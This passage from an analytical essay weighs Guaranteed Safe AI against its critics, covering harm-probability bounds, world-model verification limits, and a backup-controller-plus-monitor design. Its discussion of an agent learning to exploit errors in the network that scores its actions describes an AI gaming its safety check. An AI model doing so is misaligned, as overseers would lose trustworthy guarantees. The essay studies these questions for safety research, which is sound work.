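The theorem is little help in choosing *a* for this test, because each theory had a prior of 1/1,024 and a 95% guarantee therefore requires an *a* below about 0.00005, where the agent does very little. The test also favored the agent by always including the true theory on its list. Explosions weren't rare either, since an arm with an average reward equal to the threshold explodes half of the time. The experiment therefore supports the theorem but doesn't show that the method can bound a probability of 1 in 10,000 in an environment nobody has fully described.

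Bengio and colleagues also distinguish harm from recorded harm. Suppose the robot's fall sensor breaks in the hardest falls. A theory that predicts sensor readings will then fit the log better than one that predicts actual falls. The two theories fit equally well while the sensor works, so both stay in the set if a is small enough. If the theory about actual falls counts breaking the sensor as harmful, the agent can then avoid actions that would break it.

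The calculations require posterior probabilities over very large sets of theories, which a neural network would have to approximate. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for that network's errors and how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit them. Such exploitation is the same selection problem that arises when an optimizer searches for a policy inside a learned model.

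### Objections to world-model guarantees

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing, engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but this didn't guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

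Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He says that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure a body's initial state in enough detail. He concludes that engineers will at best obtain guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behavior over short periods.

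In a comment on the article, Martinez Suñe replies that the approach doesn't require a 0% failure rate, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm. This answers the objection that certainty is impossible, but it doesn't make the probability easier to establish, since even a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires a model error below 1 in 1,000.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, gives a broader answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees is correct if the temperature is 20. In the virus example, a verifier could reject the virus unless it can show that none of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating the body.

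This kind of caution also works for the robot, because a model that puts the chance of a fall at "at most 0.00001 per move" can be correct even if nobody knows the exact value. But someone has to show that the limit is true, and for a learned model that again takes about 300,000 moves without a fall or independent knowledge of the robot. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such knowledge is available in biology, and compares the modelling it would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann acknowledges that her proposal for biological threats is too hard for current technology.

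Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex by arguing that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow. An attacker needs only one plan that works, and a plan that fails 10% of the time is still dangerous, whereas a certificate has to cover everything the system might do, with an error smaller than the permitted probability of harm. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. But this applies less well to a trained simulator, whose assumptions are hidden in its data and weights.

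Ammann also suggests guarantees that cover shorter periods, combined with monitoring during use. In one design, a capable controller runs the system, and a simpler backup controller can return it to safety. The verifier repeatedly checks that the backup could still recover after the next two steps, so it doesn't have to prove that the capable controller is safe for a whole trip. A monitor compares the observed behavior with the model's predictions and switches to the backup if they differ.

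With a model error of 0.001 per move, a guarantee for two moves has an error of 0.002 instead of 0.1. The errors of successive checks still add up over a trip, but each check starts from the robot's observed position, so gradual drift between the model and reality can't accumulate. This protects a robot that slowly strays towards a cliff, but does little to prevent a fall that takes a single move, because the robot hits the ground before the monitor detects a difference.

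One commenter on Ammann's post says that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That objection fails if the guarantee is conditional, since a monitor can check whether its conditions still hold. The commenter also considers useful models of this kind infeasible and calls the program "vaporware". This is harder to answer without a working example, though another commenter replies that the main papers were less than two years old and that several funded projects were under way.

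The two sides disagree less about narrow systems. Ammann doesn't expect the approach to make chatbots safe, but thinks it suits areas with well-understood science and no chaotic behavior, such as electrical grids and supply chains. In those areas, engineers can often build much of the model from known physics and use data only for the remaining parameters, so the model is less likely to omit failures that the data never recorded.
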